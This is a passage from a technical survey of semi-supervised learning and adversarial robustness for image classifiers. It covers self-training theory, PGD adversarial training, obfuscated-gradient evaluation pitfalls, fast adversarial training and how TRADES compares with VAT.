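
Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, studied when consistency can turn partly wrong labels into mostly right ones. In their setting, an existing classifier assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled data. A new classifier $G$ learns these labels under a penalty for inconsistency,

$$R(G) = \Pr\big[\text{some } x' \in B(x) \text{ has } G(x') \ne G(x)\big],$$

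where $B(x)$ contains every point within a small distance $r$ of $x$ or of an augmented copy of $x$. The penalty depends on the worst point in the set, as VAT's does, whereas UDA draws its alterations at random.

Two inputs are neighbours if their sets $B$ overlap. The main assumption, called expansion, is that any small part $V$ of a class has many neighbours in that class:

$$P_i(\text{neighbours of } V) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\} \quad\text{whenever } P_i(V)\le a,$$

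where $P_i$ is the distribution of class $i$ and $c$ is the expansion factor. The second assumption, separation, is that $B(x)$ reaches into another true class for at most a small fraction $\mu$ of inputs.

The theorem requires that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong and that sets up to that size expand by more than a factor of three. Then the classifier that minimises a weighted sum of the penalty and its disagreement with the pseudo-labels satisfies

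$$\text{error} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,(\text{pseudo-label error}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu,$$

where $c$ is now the expansion factor or one divided by the largest share of wrong labels in any class, whichever is smaller. With 10% wrong in every class, an expansion factor of 5 and $\mu = 0.1\%$, the bound is 5.25%, about half the original error. As $c$ falls towards 3, the guaranteed improvement disappears.

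The proof counts disagreements between $G$ and the pseudo-labels. Suppose $G$ repeats the pseudo-labeller's mistakes on a set $V$. To be consistent, $G$ must make the same mistakes on the neighbours of $V$. If $V is large enough, expansion ensures that the neighbours with correct pseudo-labels outnumber $V$. $G$ would then disagree with more pseudo-labels by repeating the mistakes than by correcting them.

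Rigollet's bound also relied on connected regions, but the learner had to find them from the data. Wei and colleagues note that the number of unlabelled examples such methods need can grow exponentially with the dimension. Their own requirement grows only polynomially if a network can separate the classes by a wide margin. Expansion has to hold for the full distribution but not for the training sample, whose points are usually too far apart to be neighbours.

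They checked the assumption on images from a generative network, where they could search for neighbours that a finite dataset would lack. A classifier mislabelled about 6.3% of the images, and 20% of the images had a similar-looking neighbour that was mislabelled. The expansion factor was therefore about 3.2, just over the threshold. This tests only one set of mistakes, whereas the assumption covers every small set. Self-training with VAT then raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.7%. As the theory predicts, it corrected mislabelled images more often when they were close to a correctly labelled neighbour.

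Expansion fails when a class has isolated parts. If the pseudo-labeller mislabels an entire isolated part, each point's neighbours are mislabelled too, so consistency training preserves the mistake. Increasing $r$ can connect the parts, but it also raises $\mu$ as the perturbation sets reach into other classes. Augmentation that preserves the class raises $c$ without raising $\mu$, which is a mathematical argument against using a plain ball.

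The theorem also does not apply when the initial pseudo-labels are too inaccurate. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, VAT's average error in *MixMatch* was 36%, so its error exceeded a third in at least one class. A classifier trained on the labels alone, the natural source of pseudo-labels, would probably do worse. The largest gains of UDA and MixMatch therefore fall outside the guarantee. Both methods also keep revising their guessed labels during training, while the theorem applies to fixed ones.

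### Pretrained features, and where VAT remains

Oliver and colleagues had found a simpler way to learn from few labels. They trained their network on ImageNet pictures shrunk to CIFAR-10's size, then continued training on the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. The error was 12.09%, lower than any semi-supervised method achieved on the same network. It rose only to 12.91% when they removed 252 ImageNet classes similar to those in CIFAR-10. The approach did not work convincingly on SVHN, whose pictures of house numbers look quite unlike those in ImageNet.

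Pretrained networks have since become the usual starting point in computer vision. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, built new benchmarks from tasks that such networks do poorly on without further training. They adapted the networks by parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. With only the labelled images, this fine-tuning often matched semi-supervised methods that also used the unlabelled ones.

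The unlabelled images proved useful in plain self-training, where the fine-tuned networks assign them pseudo-labels. Combining the predictions of several networks and fine-tuning methods makes those labels more reliable. The theory of Wei and colleagues suggests why it is worth making the pseudo-labels more reliable, since its bound on the final error shrinks with the error of the pseudo-labels.

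Evaluation has also moved beyond small photographs. *USB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) assembled 15 classification tasks from images, text and audio, because results on images alone are weak evidence of how a method performs on other kinds of data. VAT remains attractive because it doesn't need a list of alterations that preserve an input's class, which can be hard to write down for an unfamiliar kind of input. *Joint-stochastic-approximation Random Fields with Application to Semi-supervised Learning* (2025) suggests that combining its generative-model regularisation with VAT's could improve results.

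In astronomy, *Semi-Supervised Learning for Lensed Quasar Detection* (2025) uses VAT to search for quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies, that appear as several images because a nearer galaxy has bent their light. Labelled examples are scarce. The alternative in the same paper was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, followed by a classifier trained on the compressed features of very few labelled examples. VAT was easier to train because a single network could use the whole training set, instead of dividing it between two models. It was also easier to tune, because each new setting required retraining one model instead of two.

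## Stronger searches and robust training, 2017 to 2026

Early work on adversarial training and VAT judged success mainly by accuracy on clean test images. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues made accuracy under attack the main goal and accepted lower accuracy on clean images. After ordinary training, their largest CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 3.5% after a 20-step search had changed each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Their training method raised accuracy under this attack to 45.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images to 87.3%.

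### Projected gradient descent

A single gradient step relies on a linear estimate of the loss, which can be badly wrong at the far edge of the allowed set. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Under an L-infinity limit, the search runs as follows:

1. Choose a random starting perturbation $r$ within the radius $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at $x + r$.
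3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount $a$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has moved too far to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

One round of the search is therefore

$$r \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(r + a\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+r, y)),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon\big).$$

Under an L2 limit, the step follows the normalised gradient, and the projection shortens the whole perturbation if it is longer than $\epsilon$.

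For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues perturbed each training image in seven steps of 2 brightness levels, within a radius of 8. A pixel with an original value of 100 could end anywhere from 92 to 108, and seven steps could move it most of the way across that range. They updated the weights using only the perturbed images. One random start per image was enough because the image got a new start each time it came up in training.

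PGD can still stop at a local peak in the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of test images. The searches reached similar losses but found many different perturbations, nearly perpendicular to one another. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find a much higher loss than PGD, so a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand all such attacks. The experiment supports this for the networks they tried, but other networks may have misleading gradients that cause every such attack to miss perturbations with much higher loss.

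### Results on photographs and digits

Training the same wide network in three ways on CIFAR-10 shows how much the inner search matters. All the attacks below have a radius of 8.

| Training | Clean images | One sign step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On one sign step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

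Training on single-step perturbations produced a network that looked almost perfectly robust to them but had no robustness to PGD. It was more accurate on these perturbed images than on clean ones. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to label leaking. The step depends on the true label, and it produces such a narrow set of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them. At smaller radii the loss is often close to linear, and one step is then a reasonable substitute for PGD.

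Robust training also required a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image, although they reached useful accuracy with ordinary training. A decision boundary that stays some distance from every training image has a more complicated shape than one that only separates the images.

The results were much better on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a radius of 0.3. The PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 93.2% under a 40-step attack. A stronger attack, with 100 steps from each of 20 different starts, reduced this to 89.3%.

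The network's weights may explain why digits were easier. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. These filters compared each pixel with a threshold and discarded small values. Since handwritten digits are almost entirely black and white, this removes much of the perturbation and little of the digit, which is not possible with photographs. Mądry and colleagues also built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled it on every test image.

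The digit network also seemed to resist L2 perturbations up to a length of 4.5, which is large enough that the changes could confuse people. This result may overstate the network's robustness. A pixel below the threshold has no effect on the output until it crosses, so its gradient is zero, and a gradient search may miss the benefit of changing a few pixels by a lot. Under L-infinity attacks, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the radius passed the 0.3 used in training.

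Some earlier claims of robustness were for perturbations so large that no classifier could withstand them. Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy against a one-step attack at an L-infinity radius of 0.7. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

### Whether the weight update lowers the worst loss

Like Huang and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues held each perturbation fixed while updating the weights. They justified this with Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result about functions defined as a maximum. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the highest loss within the allowed set. If the loss has continuous derivatives in the weights, the rate at which $\phi$ changes as the weights move in a direction $h$ is

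$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{r \in R^*}\; h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+r, y),$$

where $R^*$ contains every perturbation that attains the highest loss. If there is only one, the gradient of $\phi$ is simply the gradient of the loss at that perturbation, and a small enough step against it lowers the worst loss.

Mądry and colleagues went further and stated that this works for any worst-case perturbation, even when several tie. They proved that moving the weights along the gradient raises $\phi$, and inferred that moving them the opposite way lowers it. That inference fails where $\phi$ has a kink. For example, $|\theta|$ has a kink at zero and rises in both directions from there. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample in which stepping against the gradient raises the worst loss at any learning rate.

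For example, suppose a network has two weights and two perturbations tie for the highest loss. The gradients of their losses with respect to the weights are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$.

| Change to the weights | Loss at perturbation A | Loss at perturbation B | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-0.1, -0.2)$, against A's gradient | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| $(-0.1, +0.1)$, against B's gradient | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
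| $(-0.1, 0)$, against a mixture of both | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Training on either perturbation alone increases the loss on the other. Combining one third of A's gradient with two thirds of B's gives a direction that lowers both losses. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method based on this principle, called Danskin's Descent Direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as taking several adversarial examples and searching for the best combination of their gradients.

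Exact ties are rare at arbitrary weights, but training tends to create near-ties, because lowering the highest peak brings it closer to the next one. Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks of similar height, which makes near-ties plausible in real networks. A step of ordinary size can do the same harm at a near-tie as at an exact tie. Still, combining gradients has had limited practical benefit. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that it raised robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation. They could not explain why plain PGD training still did better on networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation.

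The theorem also needs a true maximum, and PGD only approximates one. Mądry and colleagues replied that a local peak is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update at least makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This argument does not cover higher peaks elsewhere. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor inner solution can yield a useless direction, or even a zero gradient that halts training. The evidence for the approximation is empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but notes that the training works well against the kind of perturbation used in training.

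Another approach treats training as a game between the classifier and the attacker. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that if the two sides take turns giving their best response, the process may never settle, even for a linear classifier. The failure in their example comes from taking turns, because the game has a unique equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve alone, and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

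Maximizing the loss can also miss perturbations that cause mistakes. PGD raises the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas robust accuracy depends on whether the prediction is correct. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each, while another perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and a single other class 0.55. The first has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second causes a mistake. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argued that using such a loss in place of the classification error is one source of adversarial training's shortcomings, including robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack declines on test images while it keeps improving on training images.

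### When the search fails and the defence looks strong

An attack may find no mistake because none exists within the radius or because it missed one. Both cases count as correct, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

The logistic model used earlier, with weights $(3, 4)$ and score 1, shows how easily an attack can miss a mistake. Multiplying its weights and score by 100 leaves every input's label unchanged and the decision boundary at an L2 distance of 0.2 from the input. But the probability of class 1 is now so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the computed gradient is zero. A gradient search starting at the input never moves and finds no mistake at radius 0.3, so the model seems to have become robust.

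*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that this kind of failure was common. It examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network, but none had a formal proof of robustness. Seven relied on gradients being useless to an attacker. Some included operations with missing or incorrect gradients, some added randomness that made each gradient unreliable, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

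When Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, within the limits that the original papers had set, six of the seven failed completely, with accuracy falling to between 0% and 9%. The seventh failed partially, with accuracy falling to 55%. The original papers had combined three of the defences with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defences alone. The other two of the nine used adversarial training without hiding gradients. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with their claim, and a related method kept 15% at about half the radius.

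Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing because of its gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients do better than attacks with access.
- Even with no limit on the perturbation, the attack does not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds mistakes that the gradient search misses.
- A larger radius does not lead to more successful attacks.

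They warned that the list might not cover every case, but later papers began to treat passing it as sufficient proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that a defence based on random noise can hide its gradients without showing the listed signs. The signs can also appear in networks with no defence. Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained wide network kept 4.1% accuracy under seven steps of PGD on its own gradients, but 0.0% under perturbations made on a separately trained copy.

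Researchers responded by adopting standard collections of attacks. The best known, AutoAttack (2020), combines four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, one looks for the nearest decision boundary, and one tries random changes using only the network's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. This guards against a badly chosen step size, an uninformative loss and, to some extent, a useless gradient. It also makes comparisons fairer, since authors no longer choose the attack on their own defence. The measured accuracy is still only an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, and an unusual defence may need an attack designed for it. Athalye and colleagues noted that a defence's author would have to show that no attack can succeed, since a single success is enough to disprove the defence.

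### The cost of PGD and the return of the single step

PGD makes training slow. With seven steps, each weight update needs eight forward and backward passes instead of one, and with 40 steps it needs 41. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues listed the difficulty of scaling adversarial training to ImageNet as one of its main limitations.

"Free" adversarial training, introduced in 2019, avoids most of the extra computation that adversarial training requires. It updates both the weights and the input perturbation using gradients from the same backward pass. It repeats every batch several times, carrying the perturbation over between repetitions, and makes proportionally fewer passes through the dataset. Its developers reported that it took the same total computation as ordinary training, and 3 to 30 times less than earlier adversarial training. On ImageNet, they reached about 40% accuracy under PGD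 after two days of training on four GPUs.

In 2020, "fast" adversarial training returned to a single sign step but started it from a random point in the allowed set. It needs only two passes per update, a quarter as many as seven-step PGD, and can come close to PGD's robust accuracy at moderate radii. However, it can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD improves for much of training, then falls almost to zero within about one pass through the data, while accuracy under the single step stays high. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on one step in 2017 ended up in this state, with 95.1% accuracy under that step and none under PGD. Starting the test attack from a random point did not expose the problem, since accuracy was still 95.0%.

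The collapse is possible because the network can lower the loss at the end of the step without lowering it along the way. Suppose the loss has risen by $4t(1-t)$ after a fraction $t$ of the step. The slope at the start is 4, so the linear estimate predicts a rise of 4 by the end. The actual rise there is zero, so a single-step search finds nothing. A search with shorter steps finds the peak of 1 halfway along, which training on the end point alone does not penalize.

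In this example, the gradient at the end of the step is the opposite of the gradient at the start. Gradient alignment, a remedy from 2020, penalises such changes of direction. It adds to the loss

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a random point in the allowed set and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is 0 if the gradients point the same way, as they would for a linear loss, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. It therefore encourages the condition under which one step is a good search. It also takes back some of the savings, because training has to differentiate the gradients themselves. Anyone using single-step training still needs to check accuracy under PGD as it proceeds, since the training loss gives no warning of a collapse.

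### PGD as a form of power iteration

PGD and VAT's power iteration were developed for different problems, but under certain conditions they perform nearly the same calculation. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) derives the connection for networks of rectified linear units. Each unit in such a network is either on or off for a given input. As long as a perturbation $r$ switches no unit, the network is exactly linear, and its class scores change by $Jr$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the scores at the input $x$.

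The operator norm of $J$ is the largest factor by which it can magnify a perturbation:

$$\|J\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|Jv\|_q,$$

with the L$p$ norm measuring the perturbation and the L$q$ norm the change in scores. If both are L2, this is the largest singular value of $J$, and the perturbation that attains it is the dominant singular vector.

Suppose PGD maximises the change in scores, $\|f(x+r) - f(x)\|_2$, under an L2 limit. Inside the linear region, the gradient points along $J^\top J r$. If the step is very long, the old perturbation becomes negligible beside it, and the projection shortens the result to length $\epsilon$, so

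$$r \leftarrow \epsilon\,\frac{J^\top J r}{\|J^\top J r\|_2}.$$

This is power iteration on $J^\top J$. VAT applies the same procedure to a matrix that also includes the effect of the scores on the probabilities.

If $J$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, $J^\top J$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the same matrix as in the earlier example of power iteration. From the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, a very long step leads to $(0.949, 0.316)$, as before. A step half as long as the radius leads only to $(0.746, 0.666)$, because the starting direction still contributes to the result. Repeated steps of either length approach $(1, 0)$.

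Roth and colleagues proved that adversarial training of this kind is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to $\epsilon\|J\|_{p,q}$ to the ordinary loss when the whole allowed set lies within one linear region, the step size tends to infinity, and the attack maximises a norm of the change in scores. The theorem covers the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms for both the perturbation and the scores.

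The two searches take equivalent steps, but this does not guarantee that they find the maximum. When the perturbation is limited in the L-infinity norm and the change in scores is measured in the L2 norm, computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large matrices. The worst perturbation can therefore be hard to find even when the network is linear near an image.

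None of the conditions holds exactly in practice, so Roth and colleagues tested how far the connection extends. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and the usual cross-entropy loss, and compared it with one trained with the operator-norm penalty. They also tried a global penalty that limits the norm of each layer's weights regardless of the data. They tuned the penalties to roughly match the clean accuracy of PGD training.

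| Training | Clean accuracy | Robustness to PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | Low |
| PGD, L2 limit | 83.6% | High |
| Penalty on $J$ at the data | 84.6% | About the same as PGD training |
| Global penalty on the weights | 81.5% | Little better than ordinary training |

PGD training and the penalty at the data greatly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian, measured at the last hidden layer on 200 test images. The global penalty hardly changed them. A good classifier should change its answer abruptly between two classes, and the global penalty discourages this even where there are no data. Adversarial perturbations lay mostly along the dominant singular vectors in all the trained networks. After PGD training or the penalty at the data, the linear approximation was also accurate throughout the radius used for training, which helps explain why the two methods agree outside the theorem's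 strict conditions.

The comparison uses PGD attacks, mostly with ten steps, although Roth and colleagues report that more steps did not change their conclusions. The match in robustness is therefore well supported for PGD attacks but less so for others.

Roth and colleagues also used the connection to explain why a single gradient step gives too little protection. The loss determines which change in scores the step is computed to produce, and this may not be the change that the network magnifies most. Finding the most magnified change usually takes several forward and backward passes through the network. The explanation assumes that the Jacobian stays nearly constant, so it doesn't account for catastrophic overfitting, in which the gradient may reverse within the allowed set.

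### Flattening the loss directly

If robust networks have nearly linear losses around the data, one can also train for that property without adversarial examples. Curvature regularisation takes a short step $h z$, usually with $z$ in the direction of the loss gradient or its sign, and penalises the change in the gradient:

$$\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

For a small step, this approximates the curvature along $z$ with the same finite difference that VAT uses to multiply a vector by a Hessian. It doesn't need a long search, but it controls the curvature only near $x$ and in the chosen direction.

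Local-linearity regularisation measures the error of the linear estimate over the whole allowed set. With $g = \nabla_x L(x)$, let

$$\gamma = \max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|L(x+r) - L(x) - g\cdot r\big|.$$

Every perturbation in the set then satisfies

$$L(x+r) \le L(x) + \epsilon\|g\|_1 + \gamma.$$

Training can lower the worst loss by reducing the three terms on the right, which are the clean loss, the slope and the departure from linearity. In the logistic model with weights $(3, 4)$, score 1 and an L-infinity radius of 0.1, these terms are 0.313, 0.188 and 0.053. Their sum, 0.554, is the worst-case loss found earlier. For a deep network, the sum may be well above the worst loss. Finding $\gamma$ is another inner maximisation, so a weak search can underestimate it and make the bound look lower than it is.

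The bound also shows the danger of penalising the slope alone. A network can have a gradient of almost zero at every data point but a steep rise just beyond, so $\|g\|_1$ is small and $\gamma$ is large. A simple attack fails on such a network because the gradients it relies on are masked.

### Stable predictions with unstable gradients

A network's output can stay nearly steady while its gradient changes a lot. The function $0.01\sin(100t)$ never moves more than 0.01 from zero, but its slope swings between −1 and 1. A penalty on changes in the output would therefore be very small, while a penalty on changes in the gradient would be large.

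Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found evidence of a similar gap in trained networks. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects the score of the predicted class, and the simplest kind is the input gradient. They trained networks on three image datasets, with and without PGD, and computed maps for 1,000 test images from each dataset that all the networks classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised accuracy under attack from 4.8% to 54.3%. It also concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable when the researchers added random noise to the image.

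A different measure, relative output stability, compares the change in the map with the change in the network's scores, and lower values are better. It got worse on all three datasets. For the simple gradient map, it rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on a set of clothing images, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The maps could therefore change noticeably while the prediction stayed the same and the scores barely changed.

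Because this is a ratio, part of the increase may come from the scores changing less, which adversarial training is meant to achieve. The maps' greater stability under random noise is consistent with this explanation. The result shows that the gradients did not stabilize as much as the outputs, but it does not establish that they became less stable in absolute terms.

Bhusal and colleagues explain the effect through curvature, though only for a single-layer model, $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$. Its gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$, so a change in the input from $x$ to $x'$ alters the gradient by at most

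$$\max|H''|\;\|w\|_2^2\;\|x'-x\|_2.$$

Limiting the change in $f$ does not directly limit $H''$. One remedy was to blur the network's internal feature maps after an early layer during adversarial training. Relative output stability (lower is better) improved on every dataset, though only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 53.9%, almost the same as without the blur.

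## The smoothness term returns in robust training, 2018 to 2026

PGD training needs each image's correct label to choose the perturbation. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which chooses the perturbation without the label. It trains on clean images with their labels and adds a penalty on the largest change in the output that any perturbation within the radius can cause. This penalty is essentially the virtual adversarial loss, with PGD in place of power iteration.

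### Two sources of error under attack

A classifier fails under attack either because it misclassifies the clean input, or because it classifies the input correctly but the decision boundary lies within $\epsilon$ of it. Zhang and colleagues call the shares of such inputs the natural error and the boundary error. The robust error is their sum:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

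Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under PGD, so its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

Both quantities count mistakes, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so TRADES minimises a smooth upper bound instead. With two classes labelled $\pm1$, let the sign of a score $f(x)$ be the prediction. If the boundary is within reach of $x$, some allowed $x'$ has $f(x)f(x') \le 0$. Take a decreasing, non-negative loss $\phi$ that is at least 1 at zero, such as $\log_2(1+e^{-z})$. For that $x'$, $\phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$ is at least 1 for any positive $\lambda$, so the average of its maximum is at least the boundary error. Older results on such losses take care of the natural error, and together they give

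$$R_{\text{rob}} - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big).$$

Here $R_\phi$ is the average loss on clean inputs, the stars mark the lowest values any classifier could reach, and $\psi$ is a function that depends on $\phi$ and, for the hinge loss, returns its input unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the bound is almost exact for some data distribution and classifier, so nobody can improve it in general. When they tested it on a real task, telling handwritten ones from threes, the bound exceeded the robust error by 0.006 to 0.007. The robust error was itself about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice as large.

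With more than two classes, TRADES minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|x+r)\big)\Big],$$

where $\beta = 1/\lambda$ and $D$ is the KL divergence. The theorem does not cover this version, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a heuristic extension.

### TRADES and VAT, term by term

| | VAT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Label term | Loss on clean labelled inputs | The same |
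| Penalty | KL divergence between clean and worst perturbed output | The same |
| Inputs penalised | Labelled and unlabelled | Labelled |
| Limit on CIFAR-10 | L2, large enough to nearly destroy the image | L-infinity, 0.031 per pixel |
| Search | Usually one power iteration | Ten sign steps with projection |
| Weight gradient | Through the perturbed output only | Through both outputs |
| Main goal | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |

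Descriptions of TRADES differ in the order of the two distributions in the divergence. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the perturbed output first. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the released code puts the clean output first, as VAT does. They also tried holding the clean output fixed during the weight update, which Miyato and colleagues had found helpful for VAT, but it made no difference in robust training on a small network.

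Like VAT's search, the TRADES search cannot start at the clean input, where the gradient is zero, so it first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel. This close to the clean input, the first step is effectively a power iteration that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry.

The random start does not solve VAT's problem with the sign of the perturbation. In the logistic model with weights $(3,4)$, a score of 1 and an L-infinity radius of 0.1, the search ends at $(-0.1,-0.1)$ with a divergence of 0.053 if the noise happens to lower the score. If the noise raises the score, the gradient keeps pointing away from the boundary and the search ends at $(0.1,0.1)$ with a divergence of 0.043. PGD on the label loss avoids this because the label determines which direction increases the loss.

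### Gains, and a related method that failed

A network trained using TRADES with $\beta = 6$ kept 56.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 0.031, about 8/255. Zhang and colleagues compared this with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. The TRADES network's clean accuracy was lower, at 84.9% compared with 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

Details of training account for about half of that ten-point lead. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) repeated PGD training with their own attack and a network as deep as the one used for TRADES. Accuracy under a 20-step attack was 52.9%, compared with 57.1% for TRADES. Under MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that aims at each wrong class in turn, accuracy was 47.1% for PGD training and 52.6% for TRADES.

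Adversarial logit pairing, proposed in 2018, also compares clean and perturbed outputs. It finds a perturbation that raises the loss on the label, then penalises the distance between the network's class scores with and without that perturbation. Its search therefore needs the label and does not look for the largest change in the scores. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye re-evaluated the method the same year and, using perturbations within the original limits, reduced its accuracy on ImageNet to 0.6%, where it had seemed strongly robust. Carmon and colleagues note that its claim of robustness on SVHN had also failed.

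The penalty can help when combined with a strong search. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several methods and tested each model with AutoAttack. Accuracy was 46.3% after PGD training, 48.4% after adversarial logit pairing and 49.0% after TRADES. Their version of logit pairing compares probabilities instead of raw scores, so it is not an exact repeat of the 2018 method. It had the lowest clean accuracy of the methods tested, at 74.0%.

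### Why unlabelled images help

Like VAT's penalty, the one in TRADES works on any image, labelled or not. Uesato and colleagues state the point as a bound. An attack succeeds only if the clean prediction is wrong or the prediction changes within the radius, so

$$R_{\text{rob}} \le R_{\text{nat}} + \Pr\big[\text{the prediction changes somewhere within } \epsilon \text{ of } x\big],$$

and the label appears only in the first term. The second term is the larger one in practice, and it is also the one that fails to carry over to new images. Mądry and colleagues' network withstood attacks on nearly all its training images but on fewer than half of the test images. More images would show the network more places where its output should be stable, whether or not anyone had labelled them.

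Both teams proved a version of this for a simple data model that Schmidt and colleagues introduced in 2018. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is $y\mu$ plus Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions, where $\mu$ has length $\sqrt d$. A natural classifier averages $y_i x_i$ over the examples and predicts the sign of a new input's inner product with that average. If the noise is not too large, one labelled example is enough for 1% error on clean inputs. For robust accuracy at L-infinity radius $\epsilon$, any method needs on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, which grows without limit as $d$ increases.

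Uesato and colleagues showed that only one of the examples needs a label. That example gives a rough classifier, which assigns pseudo-labels to $c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled inputs, where $c$ is a constant. Averaging those inputs, weighted by their pseudo-labels, gives a classifier with a robust error of at most 1%.

The method tolerates wrong pseudo-labels because it averages over many inputs. If 70% of the pseudo-labels are correct, the contributions of $\mu$ average to $0.7\mu - 0.3\mu = 0.4\mu$. This vector is shorter than $\mu$ but points the same way, and its length does not affect the sign of the prediction. The noise averages out as the number of inputs grows.

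In Carmon and colleagues' theorems, missing labels increase the number of inputs needed by a constant factor. The guarantee for self-training requires 72 times as many inputs as the guarantee with labels. If only a fraction of the unlabelled inputs belong to the two classes, the total needed grows with the inverse square of that fraction, so it quadruples when half are irrelevant. These results concern linear classifiers and two round clusters of data. They show that robustness can require more inputs without requiring more labels, but they do not show that this holds for photographs.

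### Half a million extra photographs

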